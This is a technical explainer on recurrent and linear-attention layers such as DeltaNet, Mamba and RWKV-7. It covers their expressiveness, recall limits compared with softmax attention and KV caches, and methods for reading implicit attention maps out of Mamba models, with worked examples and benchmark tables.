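DeltaNet retrieved the passkey almost perfectly, whereas Mamba-2 mostly failed to do so by 8,000 tokens. Mamba-2 did better than DeltaNet on the number test, and Gated DeltaNet, which combines the two, did far better than either. All three did poorly on long identifiers. Several large hybrid models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, now use Gated DeltaNet.

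Two further layers refine the transition. *Kimi Linear*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses a variant called KDA. As *MDN* (2026) explains, KDA replaces the single number α_t with a list, so that each key dimension fades at its own rate. RWKV-7 has the transition:

diag(w_t) − (a_t ⊙ κ_t) κ_t^T

The list w_t sets the decay, κ_t is the key under which the layer removes information, and a_t sets how much it removes in each dimension. In DeltaNet, one number controls both how much the layer removes and how much it writes. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes RWKV-7's version as a generalised delta rule with a decoupled learning rate.

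### Why the order of tokens matters

Two decays have the same combined effect in either order. Delta-rule transitions usually do not. For two keys k and k′ with write strengths β and β′, Rochau gives the difference between the two orders as:

ββ′ (k · k′) (k k′^T − k′ k^T)

Exchanging the two transitions leaves their product unchanged only if the keys are orthogonal or parallel, or if one token writes nothing. Otherwise the transitions do not *commute*.

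Suppose a token stores a value under the key (0,1). Two tokens with full write strength follow, with keys (1,0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a later token that writes nothing reads the state with the query (1,0). The stored value has a weight of −0.48 in the output if the key (1,0) comes first, and 0 if (0.6, 0.8) comes first. The query-key product between the token that wrote the value and the token that reads it is the same in both orders. A mask whose entries multiply one number per intervening token is also the same in both orders, so it cannot account for the change in weight.

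Rochau turns this into a test, which exchanges two tokens that lie strictly between a weight's source and its reader and then recomputes the weight. If the weight changes, no finite sum of masked attentions can produce the layer's weights or approach them as a limit. The test assumes that the layer computes each token's coefficients from that token and by the same rule at every position. It can also miss a difference, as with the query (0,1) in the example, where the weight is 0.36 in both orders.

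### One basis for every transition

A matrix that is not diagonal may become diagonal in other coordinates, so how a paper writes its transitions doesn't settle whether the layer is a sum of masked attentions. Rochau gives a general criterion for when one fixed change of coordinates makes every transition diagonal, for every text and position. This happens exactly when all the transitions commute with one another and each is *diagonalisable*, meaning that some choice of coordinates reduces it to multiplying each coordinate by its own number.

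If both conditions hold, each new coordinate follows its own recurrence with a scalar transition, and the layer is a sum of masked attentions. Rochau also proves that, conversely, every such sum is a layer of this kind. The proof requires the coefficients to depend only on the current token.

| Layer | Transition | Diagonal in one fixed basis? |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | One number | Yes |
| Mamba-1, gated linear attention | One number per dimension | Yes |
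| RetNet | Fixed decay and fixed rotation | Yes, with complex numbers |
| Mamba-3 | Input-dependent decay and rotation | Yes, with complex numbers |
| DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet | Identity minus a product of the key with itself, with or without decay | No, except in special cases |
| RWKV-7 | One number per dimension, minus a product of two vectors | No, except in special cases |

The special cases include a DeltaNet whose keys all point in one direction. Training could in principle produce a special case, but a small change to the model's weights would normally turn it back into an ordinary one. Two transitions that don't commute, by contrast, still don't commute after any small enough change. Kimi Linear is not in Rochau's list, but it belongs with Gated DeltaNet because its KDA layer becomes a Gated DeltaNet layer when all its decays are equal.

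Gated linear attention and RetNet directly meet the requirement about the current token. Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, however, compute their keys and queries after a short convolution over several tokens, so the strong attention form holds between the convolved vectors rather than between the original tokens.

### Letting queries and keys see the whole text

The division that merged N attentions into one also works for full matrices. Let Π_t = A_t … A_1 be the product of all transitions up to token t, and suppose that every transition has an inverse. The transitions after token s are then Π_t Π_s^(−1), and the weight becomes:

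M_ts = (Π_t^T q_t) · (Π_s^(−1) k_s)

No transitions remain, so even DeltaNet is now linear attention with a plain causal mask. Rochau proves that every layer with invertible transitions can be written this way. DeltaNet's transitions are invertible as long as the write strength is below 1.

The rewriting moves the transitions into the queries and keys. The new key of token s depends on every token up to s, so comparing it with a query no longer measures how well two tokens match. The layer must also compute and invert ever longer matrix products, which may be numerically unstable. A researcher therefore learns little about a layer from the fact that it has an attention form, unless there is a limit on what the queries and keys may depend on. Rochau also concludes from this that transitions that do not commute are not enough to prove that a layer can compute functions that diagonal layers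 cannot.

### Mamba-3 and rotations

Mamba-3 makes the transition richer but keeps it diagonal. Lahoti and colleagues replaced Mamba-2's real numbers with complex ones. Multiplying by a complex number shrinks and rotates a pair of real numbers, so each transition is now a decay times a set of rotations:

S_t = a_t R_t S_(t−1) + k_t v_t^T

The layer computes the angles in R_t from the current token. Rotations of the same pairs commute and their angles add, so the weight of token s at token t depends on the sum of the angles after s. A program can therefore rotate each query and key by the angle accumulated so far, then run an ordinary layer with a single decay per head. Lahoti and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as the original computation.

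Rotary position embedding adds the same angle for every token, so the total angle between two tokens depends only on their distance. In Mamba-3, a token can add a large angle or none, so the total measures how much of some learned kind of content lies between the two tokens.

Mamba-3 also changes the state update, adding a mixture of the current token's key-value product and the previous token's at each step. The mask becomes the usual decay mask multiplied by a matrix with two nonzero diagonals. Together with learned constants added to the queries and keys, this update makes the short convolution unnecessary. At 440 million parameters, Mamba-3 had a perplexity of 15.72 without the convolution and 15.85 with it.

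Induction requires pairing the previous token's key with the current token's value. A convolution in Mamba-2 can do this, but Mamba-3 always writes a value under its own token's key, so an earlier layer would have to build the pairing.

### What richer transitions can track

*State tracking* means keeping track of something that changes with every token. The simplest test is *parity*, which means determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. A model could do this by storing a number and reversing its sign at each 1. Mamba-2's transition multiplies the stored number by a value between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the number but never change its sign. Mamba-3 can rotate a pair of numbers by 180 degrees at each 1, which reverses both signs, and leave the pair unchanged at each 0.

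The delta rule can also change signs if the write strength β_t may exceed 1. Its transition multiplies the part of the state along the key by 1 − β_t and leaves the rest unchanged. *Deep Delta Learning* (2026) notes that this erases that part when β_t = 1 and reflects it when β_t = 2. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) explains that extending the multiplier's range from [0,1] to [−1,1] makes it possible to compute both parity and the composition of permutations.

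Permutations show why it matters whether transitions commute. Starting from the order A, B, C, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. With a write strength of 2 and a key proportional to (1, −1), the delta-rule transition swaps two entries of the state exactly, so the state can hold the arrangement and update it with every token. Commuting transitions cannot track the arrangement this way, because their product is the same in either order. Some permutations need more than one swap, and *DeltaProduct*, an extension of DeltaNet, applies several delta-rule steps per token. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026) describes a line of work that uses noncommuting transitions for such tasks.

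Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short sequences and tested them on longer ones. The scores are scaled accuracies in per cent, and Gated DeltaNet had the extended range:

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 0.9 | 47.8 | 0.9 |
| Mamba-3 without rotations | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Mamba-3 with fixed rotations | 1.6 | 20.7 | 2.6 |
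| Mamba-3 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 87.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100.0 | 99.3 | 93.5 |

The arithmetic is modular, so results wrap around after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Fixed rotations, like those in RetNet and many transformers, did not help with parity because the angle has to depend on the token. Lahoti and colleagues describe Mamba-2 as no better than guessing on the arithmetic tasks. That fits its score on arithmetic with brackets, but not its score of 47.8 on arithmetic without brackets.

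These differences do not match the division between transformers and recurrent models. According to *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026), most linear state-space models are no more expressive than a standard transformer, but DeltaNet with negative multipliers is more expressive. The paper also classes RWKV-7 and *PaTH attention*, a form of attention inspired by the delta rule, as more expressive. In expressiveness, Mamba-2 is closer to a transformer than to DeltaNet.

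The benefit for ordinary language is much less clear. In models of 1.5 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens, average accuracy on standard tests was 55.4% for a transformer, 55.7% for Mamba-2, 55.8% for Gated DeltaNet and 56.4% for Mamba-3. Mamba-3's small lead may come from its other changes, and Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that complex numbers have generally not helped language modelling. Better transitions did not make up for a fixed-size memory. On FDA, which tests how well models extract facts from documents, the transformer scored 58.4%, Gated DeltaNet 28.3% and Mamba-3 23.4%.

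### Updates as online regression

The delta rule has another interpretation, in which the state is a small model that learns while the layer processes the text. Its task is to predict each value from its key, and its squared error at token t is:

L(S) = ½ |S^T k_t − v_t|²

One step of gradient descent on this error, with step size β_t, is exactly DeltaNet's update. Yang, Wang and colleagues trace the method to Widrow and colleagues, whose 1960 work became a standard tool in signal processing. Linear attention also takes a gradient step, but on the loss −(S^T k_t) · v_t, whose gradient does not depend on the error. At the third token of the example, DeltaNet predicts 2 when the target is 6, so it adds the error of 4, while linear attention adds 6 regardless of what the state contains.

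The other layers fit this scheme with small changes. *Gated Delta Networks* describes each update as a compromise between fitting the new pair and staying close to the old state. With decay, the update stays close to a shrunken copy of the old state instead. *Longhorn* finds the best compromise exactly rather than taking one gradient step. For keys of length one, its effective write strength is β/(1 + β), which never reaches 1. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) derives DeltaNet from a state that moves continuously towards a lower error, with β_t as the length of a time step, so DeltaNet's write strength is a step size in the same sense as Mamba's Δ_t.

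The regression view explains why DeltaNet recalls associations better than linear attention, but it doesn't explain the gains in state tracking. With a write strength of 2, the third token of the example would change the stored value from 2 to 10. The correct value is 6, so the update would leave the error at 4, in the opposite direction. Yet this is the setting that lets the layer reflect its state and swap entries. Mamba-3's design also came from outside the regression view. Lahoti and colleagues say that its changes arise naturally from the theory of state-space models and don't follow immediately from linear attention or regression.

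## Why softmax attention has no fixed-size recurrent form

The exponential in softmax attention needs an infinitely long feature map, but this alone does not rule out some other recurrence with a finite state. Hu and colleagues rule out finite-state linear recurrences by examining the rank of the attention weights.

### The rank argument

A linear recurrence with N numbers in its state for each value channel can only produce weight tables whose blocks on or below the diagonal have rank at most N. Softmax attention can exceed any such limit, even with simple scores. If query i and key j have the score i × j, the table of scores has rank 1, because every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3, …). Taking exponentials turns row i into successive powers of exp(i). Since the values exp(i) are positive and all different, the new table is a Vandermonde matrix, up to a rescaling of its rows, and its determinant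 is not zero. With T queries and T keys, taking exponentials therefore raises the rank from 1 to T.

For a three-by-three case, take a text of six tokens. The first three have the keys 1, 2 and 3, and the last three have the queries 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying every score by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, makes the exponentials powers of two:

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
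| Query 2 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Query 3 | 8 | 64 | 512 |

The determinant is 3,072, which is nonzero, so the rank is 3. Linear attention could produce the scores with one number per channel, but it requires three to produce their exponentials. The same construction with 2T tokens requires T numbers per channel, so no fixed N is enough for texts of every length.

The example uses six tokens because the block has to lie below the diagonal, where later tokens attend to earlier ones. Only the rank of such a block shows how much information must pass through the state. The full causal table has zeros above its diagonal, so it has full rank whenever its diagonal entries are nonzero, even in linear attention.

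Softmax also divides each row by the sum of its exponentials. Dividing a row by a positive number leaves the matrix's rank unchanged, so normalisation does not make a fixed-size recurrence possible. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2024) shows how a recurrence could include the denominator, as a ratio of successive normalisers in the transition. These ratios cancel so that each output is divided once by its own normaliser. The obstacle is the numerator, for which the paper also uses the infinite feature map, and the rank argument shows that no finite state would be enough.

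### The KV cache as a growing state

Softmax attention is still a recurrence if the growing KV cache counts as its state. Each update appends one key and one value:

C_t = C_(t−1) followed by (k_t, v_t)

The output is a softmax-weighted average of the values in C_t. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes text-generating transformers as recurrent networks with an unlimited state. In the rank example, which is a worst case, the cache stores T values per channel from the first T tokens, and an exact linear recurrence needs at least T numbers per channel, so it cannot be more compact than the cache.

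The rank argument leaves two possibilities open. One is that a fixed-size recurrence could approximate softmax attention well, since a matrix can have full rank and still lie very close to one of low rank. If the scores in the table were multiplied by 0.1 instead of 0.69, the entries would range from 1.11 to 2.46, and lowering the largest to 2.42 would reduce the rank to 2. In the original table, the largest entry would have to fall from 512 to 320.

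Hu and colleagues conclude that no recurrent network of fixed size can represent softmax attention exactly, but the rank argument rules out only linear recurrences. With unlimited precision, a nonlinear recurrence could store a whole text in the digits of a single number. Real computers have limited precision, and *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) proves that on them any algorithm that generates text with attention needs memory proportional to the number of tokens, even when attention is sparse, unless the inputs have some special structure.

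### Sharp attention is harder to approximate

How much memory an approximation needs depends on how sharply attention selects. In the recurring three-token example, the third query has scores of 1, 0 and 1. If the layer multiplies all scores by c, the output is:

y_3 = (8 exp(c) + 1) / (2 exp(c) + 1)

At c = 1 this gives 3.53. As c grows, the output approaches 4, the average of the two values whose keys match the query. Three tokens are too few to show the difficulty, so suppose the text contains 1,000 nonmatching tokens with value 1 instead of a single one. The last column replaces the exponential with the first four terms of its series, up to the third power:

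| Scale c | One nonmatching token, exact | 1,000 nonmatching tokens, exact | 1,000 nonmatching tokens, four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.53 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.99 | 1.69 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 3.93 | 1.94 |

At a scale of 10, exact attention concentrates its weight on the two matching tokens, but the approximation gives each of them only 228 times the weight of a nonmatching token, which is too little to single them out among so many nonmatching tokens.

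Heinsen and Kozachkov (2026), in *Self-Attention at Constant Cost per Token via Symmetry-Aware Taylor Approximation*, made such polynomial approximations much cheaper. The usual feature map for the third power has an entry for every ordered product of three coordinates, although the order makes no difference to the product. They store each distinct product once and multiply it by the number of orders in which it occurs. For a head of width 64, this reduces the third power from 262,144 features to 45,760. With P terms and keys and values of lengths d_k and d_v, the whole state, including the normaliser, contains this many numbers:

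(d_v + 1) × (d_k + P − 1)! / [d_k! (P − 1)!]

For four terms, the state compares with a KV cache as follows:

| Head width | Numbers in the fixed state | Text length at which the KV cache is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,485 | 93 tokens |
| 64 | 3.1 million | about 24,000 tokens |
| 128 | 47 million | about 185,000 tokens |

The method therefore favours many narrow heads. Heinsen and Kozachkov report that four terms reproduce standard attention on sequences of up to 100,000 tokens, with errors about the size of 16-bit rounding error. They attribute this to the small coefficients of the later terms. But each coefficient multiplies a power of the query-key product, which can be large, so the same four terms would fail on scores like those in the last row of the earlier table. Their claim of arbitrary precision with constant compute holds only if the number of terms, and with it the state,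 increases with the size of the scores.

Mongaras and Larson measured how many terms of the series matter in trained language models. As they added successive powers of the query-key product, the training loss moved smoothly from that of linear attention to that of softmax attention, and with powers up to the tenth, the difference from softmax was negligible. When they started instead from linear attention with a feature map such as elu(x) + 1, extra powers helped but never brought the loss down to that of softmax. The experiment shows which function a recurrence would have to compute, but computing it this way is impractical because, for a head of width 64, all products up to the tenth power make more than 700 billion features, even without duplicates.

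Random features avoid this list of products. Hu and colleagues cite Performer, a 2021 method that uses them to approximate softmax attention. A typical version draws a random vector w from a normal distribution and gives each query or key x the feature exp(w · x − |x|²/2). The product of a query's feature and a key's feature equals exp(q · k) on average, so a layer can average over many random vectors and keep a finite state. The squared relative error is about exp(|q + k|²) divided by the number of vectors. If the query and key are identical and have length one, reducing the error to 10% takes about 5,400 independent vectors. If they are identical but long enough for their score q · k to be 10, it takes more than 10^19. Performer makes its vectors orthogonal to reduce the error.

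Keeping a random sample of the cache is another approximation, and the memory it needs also depends on how sharp the attention is. In *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) assume that all scores lie within a range of width r. Each of the n tokens then receives at most exp(r)/n of the attention. A random sample is therefore enough for a text of any length if the sample size is about exp(r) times a factor that depends on the permitted error. They also prove that, for typical score ranges, no method that keeps a weighted subset of tokens chosen before the query is known can do much better in the worst case.

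Their measurements on three transformers with 8 billion parameters suggest how large r is in practice. Queries and keys often have lengths of 15 to 20, but they never point in nearly the same direction, excluding the first token, which attracts attention whatever it contains. For most of their measurements, the guarantee saves nothing on texts shorter than about exp(0.6R²) tokens, where R² is the product of the two lengths divided by the square root of the head width. With lengths of 15 and a width of 128, that is about 150,000 tokens. Actual texts can be much easier than the worst case, and random sampling performs comparably to some more elaborate methods.

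*The risk of KV cache compression* (2026) proves that a method with no information about future queries cannot improve on the error rate of random sampling, while one with such information can achieve much lower errors. A recurrent layer also has to write its state before later queries exist.

A model can match softmax attention on a particular task without copying its exponential. Sieber and colleagues tested linear attention on associative recall, with 16 pairs in 256 tokens and 64 pairs in 512 tokens. Softmax attention had perfect accuracy throughout, and linear attention's accuracy converged to the same level as they enlarged its state. On Wikipedia text, however, 70-million-parameter models reached a training perplexity of 17.4 with linear attention and 13.2 with softmax.

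### Copying from a fixed state

A simpler argument applies to every model with a fixed-size memory, regardless of how it works internally. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that reads a random string followed by a marker and must then write the string out again. What the model writes after the marker depends only on its state, so each state leads to one output. A model with a two-bit state has four states and can produce at most four different copies. There are eight three-letter strings of a's and b's, so the model fails on at least half of them.

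In general, a model with |S| possible states copies a random string of L tokens from a vocabulary of D correctly with a probability of at most:

|S| / D^L

To copy the string correctly even half the time, a recurrent model needs a state of at least L log₂ D − 1 bits, so the state must grow in proportion to the string's length. This bound holds even with nonlinear updates, any number of parameters and unlimited computation at each step. Jelassi and colleagues also construct a two-layer transformer that copies by searching the original string for the last few tokens it wrote. Its width only has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length, but its KV cache grows in proportion to the length.

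They then trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. In another test, they trained all the models on strings of up to 50 letters until the models copied them perfectly, then tested them on longer strings. Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately. A transformer in which some heads could see only a few recent tokens remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

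The theorem does not explain these failures. Three hundred random letters contain about 1,410 bits, which fit into 45 ordinary 32-bit numbers. A Mamba model of this size has a state far larger than that. Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have room for a string without learning to store it.

Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, attribute much of the gap to training. They found that transformers learn to copy over a wide range of learning rates, the setting that determines how far each training step changes the weights. Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range, which earlier comparisons could easily have missed. The shape of the model also mattered:

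| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Strings copied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that the two families differ mainly in how well they train rather than in what they can express. Their results support this for strings that fit in the state. For longer random strings, the counting argument holds no matter how well the model trains.

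Another experiment by Jelassi and colleagues isolates the effect of knowing the query early. A model had to find a short sequence of letters, the query, in a longer string and write what followed it. When the query came after the string, recurrent models did poorly on strings longer than those in training, while transformers lost little accuracy. When the query came first, the recurrent models handled longer strings perfectly and did better than some of the transformers. A model that already has the query needs very little memory, because it can ignore everything that does not match.

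### Recall in trained language models

Jelassi and colleagues also compared the published Mamba models with Pythia transformers trained on the same data. Mamba was much worse at retrieving exact information, although its perplexity was generally lower. In one test, the models had to find one person's number in a made-up phone book included in the prompt. When the book had 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. Mamba copied ordinary sentences better than the same words in random order, probably because ordinary text is easier to compress. On shuffled text of 300 tokens, even the largest Mamba model never produced a correct copy.

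Newer recurrent layers have improved some kinds of recall much more than others. Lahoti and colleagues also tested recall in their models of 1.5 billion parameters, which had trained on texts of 2,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent on SWDE and FDA, the two tests of fact extraction, and on a "needle" test, which hides one item in a long filler text:

| Model | SWDE | FDA | Needle, 1,024 tokens | Needle, 2,048 tokens | Needle, 4,096 tokens |
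|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 32.7 | 28.3 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 49.8 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 100.0 | 53.8 | 11.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 95.4 | 50.6 |
| Mamba-3, four writes per token | 36.3 | 29.3 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 40.4 |

Mamba-3 nearly matches the transformer at finding one hidden item in 2,048 tokens, where Mamba-2 often fails. But it does no better than Mamba-2 on the two document tests. A document contains many facts, and nothing indicates which one the model will need until the end. The last model in the table adds four key-value products to its state at each token instead of one. This helps on documents without enlarging the state, so better use of the same memory closes part of the gap.

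The transformer's score of zero at 4,096 tokens has a different cause, since its cache still contains the item. The text is twice as long as any in training, and Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the transformer's rotary position embedding may not work at that length. The recurrent models lose accuracy more gradually. A needle test beyond the training length therefore measures both how much a model can store and how it handles unfamiliar positions. For exact recall, Lahoti and colleagues expect recurrent layers to be used mainly in hybrid models.

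### Transformers with bounded memory

Many transformers limit their cache, and the copying bound then applies to them too. In *sliding-window attention*, each token can attend only to the latest w tokens, so a layer can discard older keys and values. This kind of softmax attention has a fixed-size recurrent form, whose state is the last w key-value pairs. Each update appends a new pair and drops the oldest. The weight table is a band along the diagonal, and its blocks on or below the diagonal have rank at most w. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* treats a sliding window as an assumption that avoids its lower bound.

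With a window of two in the three-token example, the third token no longer attends to the first. Only the values 1 and 6 remain, which raises the output from 3.53 to 4.66. In RetNet, the first value would still contribute, but at reduced strength. A sliding window keeps recent tokens exactly and drops older ones, although a stack of such layers can still carry information from older tokens forward, one window at a time.

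A bounded cache can also be large. With keys and values of length 64, a window of 1,024 tokens stores 131,072 numbers per head, about 32 times as many as the state and normaliser of a linear attention head of the same width. A comparison between a windowed transformer and a recurrent model may therefore partly reflect the difference in memory.

Chen and colleagues describe several other methods that cap the cache without simply dropping the oldest tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the first few tokens and a window of recent ones, while H₂O keeps recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. Once the whole prompt has been processed, SnapKV uses the last part to select which earlier tokens to keep. If the prompt is a document followed by a question, SnapKV can use the question to make that selection, whereas a recurrent layer processes the document before it receives the question.

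Oren and colleagues limited the cache size of existing transformers without retraining them, using attention to decide which tokens to drop. On four tasks with long texts, the results were nearly as good as with the full cache. In some cases the cache was only an eighth of its full size, which made generation 4.8 times as fast in tokens per second. Most of the growing state was therefore unnecessary on these tasks. When a model has to copy a random string, however, it will need every token that was dropped.

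## Reading attention patterns out of recurrent layers

A transformer computes its attention weights every time it runs, so a researcher only has to save them. A recurrent layer never computes these weights explicitly, but a researcher can reconstruct its implicit attention matrix from values the layer does compute. In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) used these matrices to build what they believe were the first explanation methods for Mamba.

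### From a recorded run to a matrix

For one Mamba-2 head, the procedure is:

1. Run a text through the model and record the query C_t, key B_t, value x_t and step size Δ_t that enter the core at each token.
2. Multiply each step size by the head's learned negative number A. The result is the logarithm of that token's decay.
3. For each pair of tokens s ≤ t, add the logarithms for the tokens after s up to t, and exponentiate the sum to get the mask entry L_ts.
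4. Multiply the mask entry by the query-key product and the step size: M_ts = L_ts (C_t · B_s) Δ_s.
5. Multiply the finished matrix by the recorded values. Apart from rounding, the result should equal the head's output before the skip connection and the gate.

In the three-token example, let A = −1 and let the step sizes be 0.7, 0.1 and 0.7. The last row of the matrix is then:

| Earlier token | Sum of logarithms | Mask entry | Query-key product | Step size | Weight |
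|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

With values of 2, 1 and 6, the output is about 4.8, which matches the recurrence. Two correct maps of the same head can look different, because the step size can be counted equally well as part of the key or the value. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) counts it as part of the key. If it were counted as part of the value, the weights would be 0.45, 0 and 1.

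In Mamba-1, each channel c has its own step sizes and its own decay rate for each of its N state entries, so each channel has its own matrix:

M_ts = Δ_s[c] × the sum over n of C_t[n] B_s[n] exp(A[c,n] (Δ_(s+1)[c] + … + Δ_t[c]))

For layers such as DeltaNet, whose transitions are full matrices, a simpler way to compute the attention matrix is to run the recurrence with the recorded coefficients fixed, the value of token s set to 1 and all other values set to 0. The outputs are column s of the attention matrix.

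The number of matrices differs greatly between the two generations of Mamba. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LaTIM*, give the example of a Mamba-1 model with 370 million parameters, whose 48 layers have a residual stream of width 1,024. The mixer doubles this width. The right-hand column assumes a Mamba-2 model of the same shape with 64 channels per head:

| | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Channels in one mixer | 2,048 | 2,048 |
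| Implicit attention matrices per layer | 2,048 | 32 |
| Matrices in 48 layers | 98,304 | 1,536 |

For a text of 2,048 tokens, the Mamba-1 matrices of a single layer would contain 8.6 billion numbers, too many to inspect individually, so researchers usually average over channels. Ali and colleagues note that the matrices in a layer share a pattern because all channels use the same B and C. However, averaging gives equal weight to channels with large and small values, and entries of opposite sign cancel.

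### Explanations built on the core

Ali and colleagues compared the matrices of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with the attention weights of Pythia-160M, a transformer trained on the same text collection. They plotted the first 64 tokens of sample passages at a quarter, half and three quarters of each model's depth. The plots looked similar, and in both models links between distant tokens appeared mainly in the deeper layers. They compared these plots by eye, and the numerical tests used other models.

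Their simplest explanation method uses the averaged weights directly as relevance scores. The second, *attention rollout*, adds the identity matrix to each layer's average to represent the residual stream, then multiplies the results across layers. The third also uses gradients, which measure how strongly the predicted class depends on each block's output.

Such scores are *faithful* if they reflect what the model uses. Researchers test this by removing parts of the input and observing how the prediction changes. If the scores are faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are masked first, and slowly when the lowest-scoring pixels are masked first. The table gives the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers in per cent, averaged as 10% to 90% of the pixels are masked. The middle column comes from *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*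 (Wolf, Zimerman and Ali, 2024), which extended the matrix to the rest of the block.

| Masking order | Method | Mamba, core only | Mamba, whole block | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first (lower is better) | Weights | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 |
| | Rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| | With gradients | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| Lowest scores first (higher is better) | Weights | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
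| | Rollout | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| | With gradients | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

Ali and colleagues warn against using these tests to rank one model as more explainable than another, since models can react differently to masked pixels. Mamba's accuracy was often low whether the most or least relevant pixels were masked first, so they suspected that it was simply more sensitive to blacked-out patches. That explanation is incomplete, because in the whole-block results, better relevance scores raised accuracy from 39.6% to 51.3% with the same masking when the least relevant pixels were masked first.

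### Folding in gates and convolutions

To include the short convolution and the gate, Wolf and colleagues write the whole path as a product of four matrices:

H = G M Z K

K is the convolution matrix, and each of its rows contains the filter's few entries. Z is a diagonal matrix that applies the activation function SiLU, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, a factor between 0 and 1. These factors are the diagonal entries of Z and are fixed for a given text. M is the core's implicit attention matrix, and G is a diagonal matrix of gate values. Mamba-2 requires one more diagonal matrix for its normalisation.

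The same method covers RWKV-4 and Griffin, a Google design that combines a gated linear recurrence with local attention. In RWKV, token shift replaces the convolution, although the derivation ignores the shift's effect on the values. Both models appear in visual comparisons, but only RWKV has masking tests, which use film reviews and give results comparable to those for Mamba and BERT.

An ablation on Vision Mamba shows which parts matter. The scores have to separate an object from its background. Their overlap with the correct region, which people have outlined, is the shared area divided by the combined area.

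| Parts included | Pixels classified correctly | Overlap with the correct region |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.6% | 62.5% |
| All except the activation | 79.3% | 62.4% |
| All except the gate | 75.1% | 55.8% |
| All except the convolution | 70.0% | 50.6% |
| Core only | 72.4% | 53.2% |

The convolution matters most. Adding the gate and activation without it makes the map worse than the core alone. Part of the convolution's benefit may come from the test itself, since a convolution spreads scores over neighbouring patches and objects occupy connected regions. The whole block also does better in the masking tests, which do not depend on outlines in this way.

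Wolf and colleagues also tried to improve prompts for larger models by using explanations of a 790-million-parameter Mamba model's predictions. On Snarks, a test of sarcasm, a 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 44.5% with ordinary prompts, 53.1% with explanations from the core matrix and 56.2% with those from the whole block. On CommonsenseQA, the two kinds of explanation helped a 2.8-billion-parameter model equally.

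### From weights to contributions

Even a whole-block matrix contains only weights, and a large weight on a tiny value contributes little. LaTIM computes the vector that each earlier token adds to the mixer's output, after the gate and the final learned matrix, and measures that vector's length. This gives a single map per layer. Pitorro and Treviso adapted the idea from transformers, where researchers had combined attention weights with the sizes of the values.

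The activation function makes an exact split difficult because it acts on a sum of neighbouring tokens. For example, SiLU turns 1 into 0.73 and −1 into −0.27, which add up to 0.46, but it turns 1 + (−1) into 0. LaTIM applies the function to each term of the sum separately, which introduces an error that grew from 0.21 in the first third of a 48-layer Mamba-2 model to 0.57 in the last third. When Pitorro and Treviso retrained the model without this activation, the error disappeared and translation quality barely changed, from 83.4 to 83.3 on a standard scale. Wolf's method avoids the error by treating SiLU's sigmoid factor as a fixed number.

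*MambaLRP* (2024) treats the score of the predicted class as relevance and passes it back through the layers to the input. Its rules aim to keep the total relevance the same at each step, a property called *conservation*. The method covers the whole network, whereas an implicit attention matrix covers one mixer.

Pitorro and Treviso compared the methods on models with 13 million parameters that had learned to copy a string of 50 tokens. A good map should link each copied token to its source or an immediate neighbour. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was:

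| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Core matrix | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | not defined |
| LaTIM, length of contribution | 0.41 | 0.86 |

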